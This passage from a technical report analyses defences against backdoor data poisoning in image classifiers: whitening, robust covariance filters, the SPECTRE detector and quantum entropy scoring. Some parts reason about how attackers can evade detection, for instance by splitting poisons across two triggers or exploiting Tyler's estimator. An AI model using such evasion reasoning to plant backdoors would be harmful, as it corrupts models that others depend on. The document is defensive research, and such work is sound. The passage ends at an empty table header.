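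An attacker can also raise the required D by using two triggers. Nadakuditi and Silverstein derive the whitened spikes of two uncorrelated signals. If each signal contributes variance s after whitening, and the cosine of the angle between their whitened directions is g, the spike strengths are s(1 + g) and s(1 − g). Splitting the poisons equally between two triggers gives each about half of the original q. If both triggers move the representation the same way, the halves add up and the split doesn't help the attacker. If the whitened shifts are perpendicular, each spike has half the original strength, and the required D rises by a factor of about 1.4. In 1,000 dimensions with an estimated covariance, it would rise from 6.5 to about 9.2. Analyzing many triggers would require theory in which the number of spikes may grow with the dimension, as in *Limiting laws for extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional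 spiked Fisher matrices* (2020).

### Reusing the poisoned data

These thresholds assume a clean sample that is independent of the tested data. Nadakuditi and Silverstein consider settings such as brain recordings, where data taken before a stimulus contain only noise. A defender against poisoning has no such sample, because the threat model rules out trusted clean data.

Splitting the poisoned set in two does not solve the problem. The halves are independent, but they contain the same share of poison and so have the same population covariance. Whitening one half with the other therefore leaves no spike, as with self-whitening, and each covariance is estimated from half as many examples. Half of 5,125 examples would be too few for an invertible estimate in 4,096 dimensions.

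A defender can instead try to identify a mostly clean subset and whiten all the data with that subset's covariance. The estimate and the tested data then share most of their examples, so their sampling errors are no longer independent and largely cancel. If the subset were exactly the 5,000 clean examples, their covariance after whitening would be the identity, with no spread in its eigenvalues. The Fisher threshold would then not apply, and in this respect it is too pessimistic.

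However, the shared examples introduce their own bias. After whitening, examples used in the estimate have an average squared length of exactly p, measured from the subset's mean and ignoring a correction of order 1/m. A fresh clean example has an average squared length of about p/(1−y′), because the estimate was not fitted to it. With 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, that is 5.5 times as large. Any clean example that the defender leaves out of the estimate will therefore look like an outlier, so excluding it will seem justified. In 100 dimensions, the difference is only 2%.

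## Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

A defender has to estimate Σ from the class that contains the poison. Robust covariance estimation does this by finding and discounting the examples that distort the estimate. The accuracy required depends on how whitening uses the estimate.

### Relative error

Whitening divides the variance in each direction by its estimate, so the ratio of the estimate to the truth matters more than the difference. Suppose two clean directions have variances 1 and 0.01, and the estimate is too low by 0.009 in both. The whitened clean data then have variance 1/0.991, or about 1.01, in the first direction. In the second, the estimate is 0.001 and the whitened variance is 10, so the defender sees a large spike where there is no poison. If the estimate were too high by 0.009 instead, the whitened variance in the second direction would be 0.53, concealing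 part of any poison there.

The matrix Σ^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ^(−1/2) collects these ratios for all directions. It is the identity when the estimate Σ̂ is exact, and the relative error is its distance from the identity, ‖I − Σ^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ^(−1/2)‖, commonly measured in the spectral or Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the largest error in any one direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared errors along the eigenvectors of the error matrix, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. The spectral norm is more relevant for whitening. If it is 0.1, the whitened clean variances lie between 0.91 and 1.11.

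Apart from sampling noise, the ordinary covariance of a poisoned class has relative error q = π(1−π)D² in both norms. In the power-law example, where the top eigenvalue is 1, poison at D = 10 along the 60th direction adds only 0.04 to the variance in that direction, but the relative error of the covariance is 2.4.

### The covariance filter

SPECTRE uses a filter from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. The filter looks for directions in which the fourth moment is too large for the variance. Let k be the number of dimensions and ε the assumed fraction of corrupted samples. The steps are:

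1. Split the examples into two halves, pair them off, subtract one member of each pair from the other and divide by √2. The difference x between two clean examples has mean zero and covariance Σ, so the unknown mean drops out.
2. Compute the second-moment matrix Σ′ of the remaining differences. Discard any difference with an extreme squared length xᵀΣ′⁻¹x.
3. Whiten the differences with the current estimate, y = Σ′^(−1/2)x.
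4. Consider the quadratic polynomials Q(y) = (yᵀAy − tr A)/√2, where A is a symmetric matrix whose squared entries sum to 1. Find the one with the largest mean square. For Gaussian data with covariance Σ′, the mean square is 1 for every choice of A.
5. If the largest mean square is at most 1 + Cε log²(1/ε), for some constant C, stop and return Σ′.
6. Otherwise, discard the differences for which Q lies too far from its median, and return to step 2.

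The defender then whitens the original examples with the result and estimates their mean with a second, simpler filter. As long as some direction still has a variance clearly above 1, this filter projects the examples onto that direction and drops those in the tail.

Step 4 amounts to PCA on products of coordinates. Each matrix yyᵀ becomes a vector of length k², and the best A is the top eigenvector of a k² × k² matrix. For k = 100, that matrix has 100 million entries. Hayase and colleagues avoid storing it by computing only its products with vectors. Each product takes time proportional to nk² for n samples. They report that this made the calculation several orders of magnitude faster.

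### Why a cluster of poisons raises the fourth moment

In the running example of 125 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples, with D = 10 and equal covariances, about 4.8% of the pairs contain one poisoned and one clean example. The difference in each mixed pair is centred at +7.07 or −7.07 clean standard deviations along the poison's direction. Pairing nearly doubles the share of corrupted samples and divides their shift by √2, so the variance in that direction stays at 1 + q = 3.38. Pairing also makes the distribution symmetric, so skewness can no longer reveal the poison, and the fourth moment is the next one to try.

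Along the poison's direction, the fourth moment of the differences is 136, compared with 34 for a Gaussian with the same variance of 3.38. After whitening with Σ′, the variance is 1 but the fourth moment is 11.9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The polynomial Q = (y² − 1)/√2 therefore has a mean square of 5.5 instead of 1. Q is around 10 for the mixed pairs and below 2 for nearly all the clean pairs, so a threshold between these values removes the poison.

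For a cluster that makes up a fraction f of the pairs, the mean square of this Q is

1 + ½(1/f − 3) (q/(1+q))².

For the same added variance q, a rarer cluster is easier to find, because it has to lie further out.

The filter's accuracy follows from the same reasoning. If a fraction ε of the samples adds e to the variance in some direction, their average squared distance along it is about e/ε, so they add at least e²/ε to the fourth moment. The filter stops only when the excess fourth moment is of order ε log²(1/ε) or less, so the remaining poison can add at most about ε log(1/ε) to the variance.

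However, the theoretical cut-off is far too high for this example. In the proof, step 6 discards a sample only if Q is more than 10 log(1/ε) from its median. At ε = 0.025 this is 37, or 30 if ε is doubled to allow for the pairing. But after whitening with Σ′, a cluster that makes up 4.8% of the pairs can't have an average squared length above 1/0.048 ≈ 21 along its direction, which limits Q to about 14 however far the poison lies from the clean data. The filter with these constants would therefore remove none of the poison. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds only for sufficiently small ε and allows an unspecified constant in the error.

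Diakonikolas and colleagues encountered this problem when a naive implementation of an earlier version removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios. They therefore use a binary search to find a cut-off that discards between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the samples. The filter's practical performance depends on this heuristic, for which they give no proof.

### The guarantee and the samples it needs

For Gaussian data with mean zero, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, given k²/ε² samples up to logarithmic factors, the filter returns an estimate with relative Frobenius error of order ε log(1/ε) with probability at least 9/10. The result holds for arbitrary corrupted samples, not only tight clusters, even if the adversary chooses them after seeing all the clean ones.

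Hayase and colleagues first reduce the data to at most about 100 dimensions by PCA, but the theorem still requires far more examples than they have. With constants and logarithms ignored and ε = 0.025, the comparison is:

| Dimensions k | k²/ε² | Clean examples available |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 640,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 16,000,000 | 5,000 |

Much of this requirement would remain even if the data were clean. The sample covariance of n clean Gaussian examples in k dimensions has a relative Frobenius error of about √(k(k+1)/n). For 5,000 examples this is 0.29 in 20 dimensions and 1.42 in 100, whereas the theorem's target, ε log(1/ε), is 0.09. Even with every poisoned example removed, reaching 0.09 would take about 49,000 examples in 20 dimensions and 1.2 million in 100. The spectral error for 5,000 examples is much smaller, about 0.13 in 20 dimensions and 0.30 in 100, so a defender can miss the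 theorem's target by a wide margin and still whiten reasonably well.

The number of polynomials is a second obstacle. In 100 dimensions there are 5,050 independent quadratics but only 2,562 pairs, so some quadratic will have a large mean square by chance. If the Marchenko–Pastur edge is roughly right for products of coordinates, the largest mean square in clean Gaussian data would be about 5.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.7 in 20. The poison at D = 10 has a true mean square of 5.5, which sampling noise would raise to nearly 8 in 100 dimensions, so it would probably still rank first. But after the poison was removed, the largest mean square would still be about 5.8, so it would be hard to tell that the filter should stop.

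Experiments suggest that the filter needs much less data than the theorem requires. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on synthetic Gaussian data in 10 to 100 dimensions with ε = 0.05, using 200 samples per dimension. In 100 dimensions they used 20,000 samples, while the formula calls for 4 million. The filter's error was only about 0.0001 higher than the error of the covariance computed from the uncorrupted samples, both when Σ was the identity and when one direction had 11 times the variance of the others. This comparison leaves out the sampling error that both estimates share, and the clean data satisfied the Gaussian assumption exactly. On real representations with far fewer samples per dimension, SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125 poisons in a one-pixel attack, while whitening with the ordinary sample covariance removed 51.

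### Could a better algorithm use fewer samples?

About k samples are enough in principle to estimate Σ to within 10% in spectral norm, even with corruption, but the known methods that achieve this take exponential time. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give evidence that fast algorithms must use more samples. They prove that a fast statistical-query algorithm needs about k² samples, where a slow one needs about k. Statistical-query algorithms learn about the data only through estimated averages of functions of a single example, and they include PCA, moment methods and many other standard techniques. The bound concerns running time, and it doesn't exclude a fast algorithm of some other kind. This gap between fast and slow algorithms doesn't arise in Frobenius norm, because estimating Σ to within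 10% in that norm takes about k² samples even without corruption.

The quadratic trade-off applies when the corrupted fraction stays fixed as the dimension grows. Smaller fractions require fewer samples. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the covariance to within 10% in every direction from slightly more than ε²k² + k samples. It also gives nearly matching lower bounds for low-degree polynomial tests, another broad class of algorithms. When ε is well below 1/√k, the term k dominates and standard estimators already work.

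Comparing lengths suggests why. Poison that adds e to the variance lies at a squared distance of about e/ε, while the squared length of a whitened clean example has a standard deviation of about √(2k). If ε is much smaller than 1/√k, length alone is enough to detect the poison.

In 100 dimensions, 1/√k is 0.1 and ε²k² + k is about 106, so 5,000 examples may be plenty. In all 4,096 dimensions, the poison share of 0.024 exceeds 1/√k, and the formula gives about 14,600 examples. Dimension reduction therefore matters even under the more favourable theory. These counts again leave out constants and logarithms, and the algorithm's running time is a power of n whose exponent increases as the number of samples approaches the limit.

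### Clean data that are not Gaussian

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a 2019 survey, explains where the filter depends on the Gaussian assumption. Estimating a covariance is the same as estimating the mean of the matrix xxᵀ, and robust mean estimation requires a prior bound on how much xxᵀ varies, which is a fourth moment of the data. For a Gaussian, the covariance determines the fourth moments, so each improved estimate of Σ also improves the bound. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) extends a similar guarantee to some non-Gaussian data with light tails, but still requires the data's fourth moments to match those of a Gaussian.

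Neural representations may not satisfy this condition. Suppose that 125 of the real deer were photographed in snow, and that the network shifts their representations by ten standard deviations along one direction. The fourth moment along that direction then equals the poison's, so the filter discards the snow pictures and its estimate of the variance falls from 3.38 to 1. When the defender whitens with this estimate, the snow pictures produce a spike of 3.38, the same as a backdoor at D = 10. If the class also contains real poison, the defender may use up some of a limited number of removals on snow pictures instead of poison.

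Heavy tails have a similar effect without any cluster. If one clean direction follows a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the mean square of Q in that direction after pairing is 2.5, as high as for 125 poisons at D ≈ 5.4.

In the 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the filter removed some rare legitimate examples along with the outliers. They used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. The first two principal components of this data resemble a map of Europe. After they added artificial outliers, the filter removed most of them and largely restored the map. It also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, and the researchers consider it reasonable for any robust method to treat these four as outliers.

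This would be a more serious problem for a poison detector, which has to tell rare clean examples from poisoned ones. Hayase and colleagues found that SPECTRE could fail completely with as few as 60 dimensions, which they attribute to badly behaved clean data in the lower principal components.

### Other robust estimators

The minimum covariance determinant is an older method that fixes a proportion of the examples to keep, often between half and three quarters, and selects the subset of that size whose covariance has the smallest determinant. It then rescales that covariance to correct for the trimming. Finding the best subset exactly is a combinatorial problem, so the usual fast algorithm starts from some subset, computes its mean and covariance, keeps the examples closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, and repeats.

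This method could work well in the running example with 100 dimensions. When the algorithm starts from all the data, the squared lengths of the poisoned examples exceed those of clean ones by about two standard deviations. Keeping the closest 75% removes roughly nine tenths of the poisons. This makes the covariance much cleaner, so the excess rises to more than five standard deviations and the next round removes nearly all the remaining poisons. However, the method also discards a quarter of the clean examples, including most rare groups. In 4,096 dimensions it fails because the covariance of a subset of 3,844 examples is not invertible.

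The minimum volume ellipsoid, a closely related estimator, is provably robust but hard to compute. Diakonikolas and colleagues write that the known heuristics for computing it work poorly in high dimensions. In their experiments, a version based on random subsets had much larger errors than the filter.

Tyler's estimator avoids heavy tails by ignoring how far each example lies from the centre. It solves

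Σ̂ = (k/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ/(xᵢᵀΣ̂⁻¹xᵢ),

which gives each example a weight inversely proportional to its squared Mahalanobis length. A simple iteration finds the solution, usually with little more data than dimensions. The method suits elliptical data, whose density is constant on ellipsoids, however heavy the tails are. It determines Σ only up to an overall scale, which is enough for ranking examples.

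It is vulnerable to concentrated corruption and can break down when slightly more than a fraction 1/k of the samples lie along one line, which is only 1% in 100 dimensions. The poison lies close enough to a line to do damage. Applying the equation to paired Gaussian data with 125 poisons at D = 10 leaves about half of the poison's added variance in the estimate in 20 dimensions and almost nine tenths in 100. After whitening, the remaining spike strength is about 0.6 in 20 dimensions, well above the threshold of 0.06. In 100 dimensions it is about 0.1, below the threshold of 0.14, so PCA would miss a poison that is easy to detect with the true covariance.

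For data with an uneven spectrum, *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) replaces the dimension in the error bound with the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. For 100 clean variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective rank is only 5.2. The method needs a preliminary estimate, which a defender can compute efficiently from a number of contaminated samples proportional to k.

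This saving helps little with whitening, because the bound limits absolute error, while whitening needs small relative error in every direction. With 5,000 examples and an effective rank of 5.2, the absolute error from sampling is of order √(5.2/5,000) ≈ 0.03. That is small compared with the largest variance, which is 1, but three times the variance of the 100th direction. If the defender first whitened the data roughly, absolute and relative error would be nearly equal, but the effective rank would again be close to 100.

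Other methods relax the Gaussian assumption. Oliveira and Rico (*Improved covariance estimation*, 2022) require only a bound on moments of order four or higher, relative to the variance in each direction. Their estimator matches the error rates that the sample covariance has on Gaussian data, and one version is also optimally robust to corruption. *Covariance Estimation* (2022) gives bounds that combine heavy tails, corruption and effective rank. Minsker and Wang (*Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices*, 2022) assume that Σ has exactly or approximately low rank, and describe efficient ways to approximate their estimator. According to *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024), a covariance estimator that is optimal against adversarial corruption is also optimal against heavy-tailed contamination, under a fourth-moment condition.

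Weaker assumptions about the clean data lower the best possible accuracy. If the defender knows only that fourth moments are bounded, the rarest 2.5% of clean examples may account for on the order of √0.025, or 16%, of the variance. The defender cannot tell from the sample alone whether to count that variance as clean. With Gaussian data, the corresponding uncertainty is closer to ε, so the filter can be more accurate.

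The main options compare as follows:

| Estimator | Clean data | Samples needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance filter | Gaussian fourth moments | About k²/ε² for the guarantee | Repeated PCA on products of coordinates |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Elliptical, with a compact majority | Several times k | Exact search infeasible; fast heuristics |
| Tyler's estimator | Elliptical, any tails | Slightly more than k | Simple iteration, but tolerates only about 1/k corruption |
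| Moment-based estimators | Bounded fourth or higher moments | About k for relative error | Fast algorithms unlikely at this sample size if the corrupted fraction is fixed |

The last entry follows from the statistical-query bound, since Gaussian data also satisfy the moment conditions.

### A theorem for SPECTRE-style filtering

An accurate covariance estimate doesn't guarantee that a detector removes the right examples. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) prove a result about the examples themselves. They describe it as the first theoretical justification for backdoor defences based on robust covariance estimation. They study federated learning, where a server trains a shared model without seeing the clients' raw data. Each client sends the average representation of its examples with the target label, and the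 server filters out suspicious clients.

The defence, called shadow learning, trains two models. The first learns from all clients and may acquire the backdoor. The second learns only from clients that pass the SPECTRE filter, and its training stops early. When the first model predicts the target label, the defence uses the second model's prediction instead.

The theorem assumes that clean and poisoned representations come from two Gaussian distributions. The poisoned distribution must have lower variance than the clean one in every direction, by at least a factor ξ < 1. In this report's notation, the conclusion holds for any chosen whole number m if the poison share π is small enough, there are about k²/π³ samples up to logarithms, and

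D ≥ c √(log(1/π) + ξ).

The share of poison after filtering is then at most c′πᵐ with probability at least 9/10. The constants c and c′ depend only on m.

The condition on D ensures that the spike dominates the error in the covariance estimate. The whitened spike strength is about πD² and the error is of order π log(1/π), so the spike dominates once D² exceeds a constant times log(1/π). The top eigenvector then points close to the poison's direction, and the filter can separate the groups along it.

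For π = 0.025 and m = 3, the bound is 0.000016 if c′ is 1, which would mean less than one poison in 5,125 examples. But the bound requires about 26 million samples in 20 dimensions and 640 million in 100, forty times as many as the covariance guarantee. Wang and colleagues don't specify the constants, so a defender can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular D is large enough.

The assumption about the poison's variance excludes some realistic attacks. If an attacker splits the poisons equally between two triggers whose whitened shifts are perpendicular and 10 units long, the two clusters are 14.1 units apart, and the variance between them is 50, far above the limit of 1. The theorem also has no parameter for the number of principal components that SPECTRE keeps, so it doesn't guarantee that dimension reduction preserves the poison's direction.

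The Gaussian assumption is more plausible for averages over a client's examples than for individual examples, because averaging reduces the influence of rare values. But when clients hold different kinds of data, their averages can differ even without poison.

The theorem bounds the poison that survives one application of the filter, but a federated model may train for thousands of rounds. Wang and colleagues tested SPECTRE on handwritten characters, without the second model and with 3% of clients malicious. The attack's success rate approached 100% over 12,000 rounds because the few poisoned updates that passed the filter in each round were enough to implant the backdoor.

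## Quantum entropy scoring

After whitening, the defender has one rescaled vector for each example and must turn each vector into a score to choose which examples to remove. The two obvious scores fail on different kinds of poison, and quantum entropy (QUE) scoring is a compromise between them.

### Two simple scores

Let h be an example's whitened representation, measured from the estimated clean mean, and let k be the number of dimensions. The first simple score is the squared length divided by k, ‖h‖²/k, which treats all directions alike. The second, used by the PCA defence, is the squared projection (v₁·h)² onto the top eigenvector v₁.

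Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned examples to 5,000 clean ones, 300 with one trigger and 200 with another. The representations have 100 dimensions and are perfectly whitened. Each trigger shifts the representation by 5 clean standard deviations, and the two shifts are perpendicular.

Each shift adds 25 to the average squared length ‖h‖², which is only 1.8 times the clean standard deviation of about 14, so many clean examples score higher than the poisoned ones. The shift is large in its own direction, but chance variation in the other 99 directions masks it in the total.

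Projection has the opposite problem because it scores examples along only the top eigenvector. The variance is 2.36 along the first shift, 1.91 along the second and 1 in every other direction, so the top eigenvector points along the first shift. Projection easily finds the 300 examples with that shift. The other 200 poisoned examples have no shift in that direction, so their scores look exactly like those of clean examples.

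QUE scoring uses all the directions and gives more weight to those with more variance. A defender could instead score examples by their projections on the top two eigenvectors, but would have to know that two was the right number.

### Deriving the score

If clean data have variance at most about 1 in every direction, any much larger eigenvalue of the sample covariance must come from outliers. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, therefore look for weights on directions that favour high variance but still cover many directions.

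Let Σ̃ be the covariance of the whitened data, clean and poisoned together, with eigenvalues λⱼ and eigenvectors vⱼ. A symmetric matrix U with no negative eigenvalues and trace 1 describes a set of weights. Its eigenvectors are the directions, and its eigenvalues are their weights, which add up to 1. The method chooses U to maximize

β tr(UΣ̃) + S(U), where S(U) = −tr(U log U).

The first term is β times the weighted average variance. The second is the von Neumann entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of the weights and is largest when they are all equal. A larger β therefore gives high variance more priority over equal weights.

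For any given weights, the average variance is highest when U uses the eigenvectors of Σ̃ and puts the larger weights on the larger eigenvalues. The entropy does not depend on the directions at all. The problem is then to choose weights wⱼ that maximize

Σⱼ (βλⱼwⱼ − wⱼ log wⱼ)

while adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one direction to another must make no difference, so βλⱼ − log wⱼ has to be the same for every j. This gives

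wⱼ = exp(βλⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(βλᵢ), or U = exp(βΣ̃) / tr exp(βΣ̃).

The matrix exponential exp(βΣ̃) has the same eigenvectors as Σ̃, with each eigenvalue λⱼ replaced by exp(βλⱼ). The QUE score of an example is its quadratic form in U:

τ = hᵀUh = Σⱼ wⱼ (vⱼ·h)².

The word "quantum" refers only to the entropy. In quantum mechanics, a matrix like U describes the state of a system and S(U) measures its uncertainty. The outlier score uses the same formula, but no quantum physics or quantum computer.

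The two simple scores are limiting cases of the quantum entropy score τ. At β = 0, only the entropy term matters, so U = I/k and τ = ‖h‖²/k. As β tends to infinity, all the weight goes to the top eigenvector and τ becomes (v₁·h)². If several eigenvalues are tied for largest, their eigenvectors share the weight equally.

### Two normalizations

The formula as it stands depends heavily on the size of the eigenvalues. With a top eigenvalue of 10 and the rest at 1, β = 4 gives the top direction e³⁶ times the weight of any other, which is projection in all but name. Both practical versions therefore rescale the exponent:

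- Dong and colleagues divide Σ̃ by its top eigenvalue, so wⱼ is proportional to exp(βλⱼ/λ₁).
- SPECTRE divides Σ̃ − I by the top eigenvalue minus 1, so wⱼ is proportional to exp(β(λⱼ−1)/(λ₁−1)).

Subtracting the identity has no effect, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. The versions therefore differ only in the denominator, which matters a great deal when the poison is weak. Suppose there are 100 dimensions, the top eigenvalue is 1.5, the rest are treated as exactly 1, and β = 4. The top direction then gets a weight of about 0.04 in the first version and 0.36 in the second. Equal weighting would give it 0.01. The first version would need β = 12 to match SPECTRE's weights in this example.

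In the first version the weight also depends on the strength of the spike:

| Top eigenvalue | Weight, dividing by λ₁ | Weight, dividing by λ₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The low weights understate how well the scores separate poisoned examples from clean ones, because chance variation in the other 99 directions partly averages out. For example, a top eigenvalue of 1.5 could come from 100 poisoned examples among 5,000, at D = 5. The average poisoned score then exceeds the average clean score by 1.8 standard deviations of the clean scores for squared length, 6.3 for the first version, 17.4 for SPECTRE's version and 17.7 for projection.

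The same measure shows what QUE scoring gains in the example with two triggers:

| Score | First trigger, 300 examples | Second trigger, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length (β = 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| QUE, β = 4, dividing by λ₁ | 12.0 | 5.5 |
| QUE, β = 4, dividing by λ₁ − 1 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| Projection (β → ∞) | 17.7 | 0 |

These figures are approximate, because the scores have skewed distributions and the calculation omits sampling noise. Still, either version of QUE separates both groups well, while each simple score separates at least one of them poorly.

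SPECTRE's version becomes unstable when the top eigenvalue is close to 1. With β = 4 and eigenvalues of 1.01 and 1.00, the first direction gets 55 times the weight of the second, although their variances differ by only 1%. If the covariance estimate is slightly too large and every eigenvalue falls below 1, the denominator turns negative and directions with less variance get more weight. With the same β and eigenvalues from 0.90 to 0.98, the direction with the least variance gets about nine million times the weight of the direction with the most.

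This is most likely to happen with labels that contain no poison. If the defender knew the covariance exactly, sampling noise in 5,000 examples of 100 dimensions would still push the top eigenvalue to about 1.3, but estimating the covariance from the same examples cancels much of that noise. Setting a minimum value for the denominator would be a simple safeguard, and dividing by λ₁ avoids the problem altogether.

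The effect of a given β also depends on the number of dimensions, k. With a single spike, SPECTRE's version gives the top direction a weight of e^β/(e^β + k − 1). At β = 4 this weight is 0.74 in 20 dimensions, 0.36 in 100 and 0.01 in 4,096. To keep the weight at one half, β must grow logarithmically with k, from 4.6 in 100 dimensions to 8.3 in 4,096.

### The mean score

The average score over all n examples has a simple form. Since Σ̃ is the average of hhᵀ,

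(1/n) Σᵢ hᵢᵀUhᵢ = tr(UΣ̃) = Σⱼ wⱼλⱼ.

The mean QUE score is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of Σ̃, with the same weights as the scores. It equals the plain average of the eigenvalues at β = 0 and rises towards the top eigenvalue as β grows. For perfectly whitened clean data without sampling noise, it is exactly 1.

For the spike of 1.5 in 100 dimensions, the mean score is 1.005 at β = 0, 1.18 at β = 4 in SPECTRE's version, and 1.5 in the limit β → ∞, where the score reduces to projection. The mean score measures how much variance the poison has added, and the defender can compute it without knowing which examples are poisoned. SPECTRE uses it to choose the number of dimensions and to guess the target label.

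The identity requires the scores and Σ̃ to use the same centre. Dong and colleagues subtract the mean when they define the score, but their outlier detection algorithm, as printed, omits this subtraction from its final step. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews, one reviewer asked whether the algorithm was missing a centring step. SPECTRE avoids this ambiguity by first subtracting a robust estimate of the clean mean from the data.

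### Why clean data must be nearly isotropic

QUE scoring gives more weight to directions with high variance, whatever the source of that variance. In the power-law class, the clean variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, here in 100 dimensions, with 125 poisoned examples at D = 10 along the 60th direction. Without whitening, the version that divides by λ₁ gives a weight of 0.31 to the first clean direction and 0.007 to the poison's direction at β = 4. The poisoned examples therefore score only about 0.03 clean standard deviations above the clean average, compared with about 60 after perfect whitening.

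Imperfect whitening leaves false spikes, which cause a milder form of the same problem. QUE scoring weights them as heavily as poison spikes of the same size, so clean examples may receive the highest scores.

Scores of this kind miss some outliers even in perfectly isotropic data. The reviewer who asked about centring also raised the case of outliers that all sit exactly at the clean mean. These add no variance in any direction, so the scores cannot single them out. The equivalent for a backdoor would be a trigger that left the representation at the chosen layer looking ordinary.

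### The 2019 experiments

Dong and colleagues tested the score on three collections of data in which they knew the outliers:

- **Synthetic data.** The inliers were Gaussian with identity covariance in 128 dimensions. The outliers formed tight clusters on both sides of the mean, along a chosen number of perpendicular directions. These data needed no whitening.
- **Word embeddings.** The inliers were 100-dimensional vectors for the words in a passage of about 1,000 words from a Sherlock Holmes novel. The outliers came from the first paragraphs of featured Wikipedia articles. Another passage from the novel supplied the covariance for whitening.
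- **Images.** The inliers were about 4,500 CIFAR-10 images, using only the red channel, which gives 1,024 dimensions. Another 500 or so images had one pixel set to a fixed value, with a different pixel and value for each group. About 5,000 fresh images supplied the covariance.

The image test resembles detecting a one-pixel backdoor from raw pixels instead of from a network's representations. In both tests on real data, the researchers whitened the data using separate clean examples, which a defender against poisoning doesn't have.

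Dong and colleagues compared QUE with the two simple scores, two methods based on distances to nearby examples, and two standard outlier detectors, isolation forest and elliptic envelope. They measured the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On all three collections, QUE beat both simple scores over a wide range of β, by an average of at least one standard deviation across 20 trials. A good general choice was β = 4. In the synthetic data, as the number of outlier directions rose, the best β fell and QUE's advantage over projection grew. This agrees with the derivation, since more outlier directions require more even weights.

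The synthetic test strongly favours methods that look for shared directions. When a fifth of the data is corrupted along ten directions, each outlier's squared distance from the mean is about 50, while an inlier's averages 128, so scoring by this distance ranks the outliers below the inliers. The outliers also form such tight clusters that each is closer to its neighbours than any inlier is, so scores based on distance to neighbours rank them too low as well.

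On a collection of internet advertisements from earlier studies, where a tenth of the data were outliers, the ranking was very different:

| Method | Probability of ranking an outlier above an inlier |
|---|---|
| Projection on the top eigenvector | 0.539 |
| QUE, β = 4 | 0.626 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
| Squared length | 0.723 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.855 |

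Dong and colleagues explain that these outliers are easy to identify one at a time, because they lie unusually far from their neighbours. QUE did better than projection but worse than squared length, so an intermediate β isn't always the best choice. However, they left these data unwhitened to match the earlier studies, so it's unclear from this test how much of the gap whitening would have closed.

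Another NeurIPS reviewer considered the comparison methods rather weak. The reviewer asked for measured running times and for a comparison with a slower but stronger robust estimation method, to find out whether QUE gives up accuracy for speed.

### Computing the scores

Dong and colleagues developed QUE scores mainly to estimate the mean of corrupted data, and they originally used the entropy for speed. Earlier filters, such as the one SPECTRE uses to estimate the mean, work on one direction at a time. An adversary who spreads the corruption over d perpendicular directions can force such a filter to run for about d rounds. QUE scores act on many directions at once, which reduces the number of rounds to about (log d)².

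For n examples in d dimensions, the whole algorithm takes time proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors. The fastest earlier methods took nd² or nd/ε⁶, whichever was smaller. If the clean covariance is at most the identity, the error in the estimated mean is of order √ε plus sampling error, which is the best possible up to constants and logarithms. The theorem does not guarantee that a single round of scoring ranks the outliers first.

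The direct way to compute the scores is to form Σ̃ and take its exponential. This needs memory for d² numbers and time of order nd² + d³. It is easy in the 100 or fewer dimensions that SPECTRE uses, and Dong and colleagues ran it in about 1,000. For larger problems they use an approximation called sketching:

1. Rewrite the score, up to a constant, as the squared length of exp(βΣ̃/(2λ₁))h. The constant doesn't affect the ranking.
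2. Replace the exponential with a polynomial in Σ̃ of degree about log d.
3. Multiply the polynomial by a random matrix with only about log(n + d) rows. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a matrix approximately preserves the lengths of all n vectors with high probability.
4. Build this product by multiplying repeatedly by the data matrix and its transpose, without ever forming Σ̃.
5. Multiply each example by the resulting short matrix and take the squared length.

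The total running time is again proportional to nd, up to logarithmic factors. For the version used in mean estimation, Dong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every approximate score is within about 10% of the exact one. In synthetic data with 8,192 dimensions and 12 or 15 outlier directions, the approximate scores still beat both simple scores.

Whitening then becomes the slow step, because even forming the clean covariance takes time of order nd². Dong and colleagues tried rescaling only the 30% of directions with the most clean variance. On the CIFAR-10 images, this still noticeably outperformed the simple scores.

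The shortcut could easily hide poison in the directions it does not scale. In the power-law example, it would set the variance along each of the first 30 directions to 1, while the poison along the 60th would have a variance of only 0.056. Using the shortcut safely would require scaling the remaining directions too, at least by a common factor.

### SPECTRE's comparison of β

Hayase and colleagues tested five values of β on poisoned representations, with robust whitening and their own normalization. In their m-way attacks, the attacker divides the poisoned images into m groups and gives each group a different coloured pixel. At test time, all m pixels appear together. The table gives the number of poisoned examples that remained after the defender removed 1.5 times as many examples as there were poisons:

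| Attack | Poisoned examples | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
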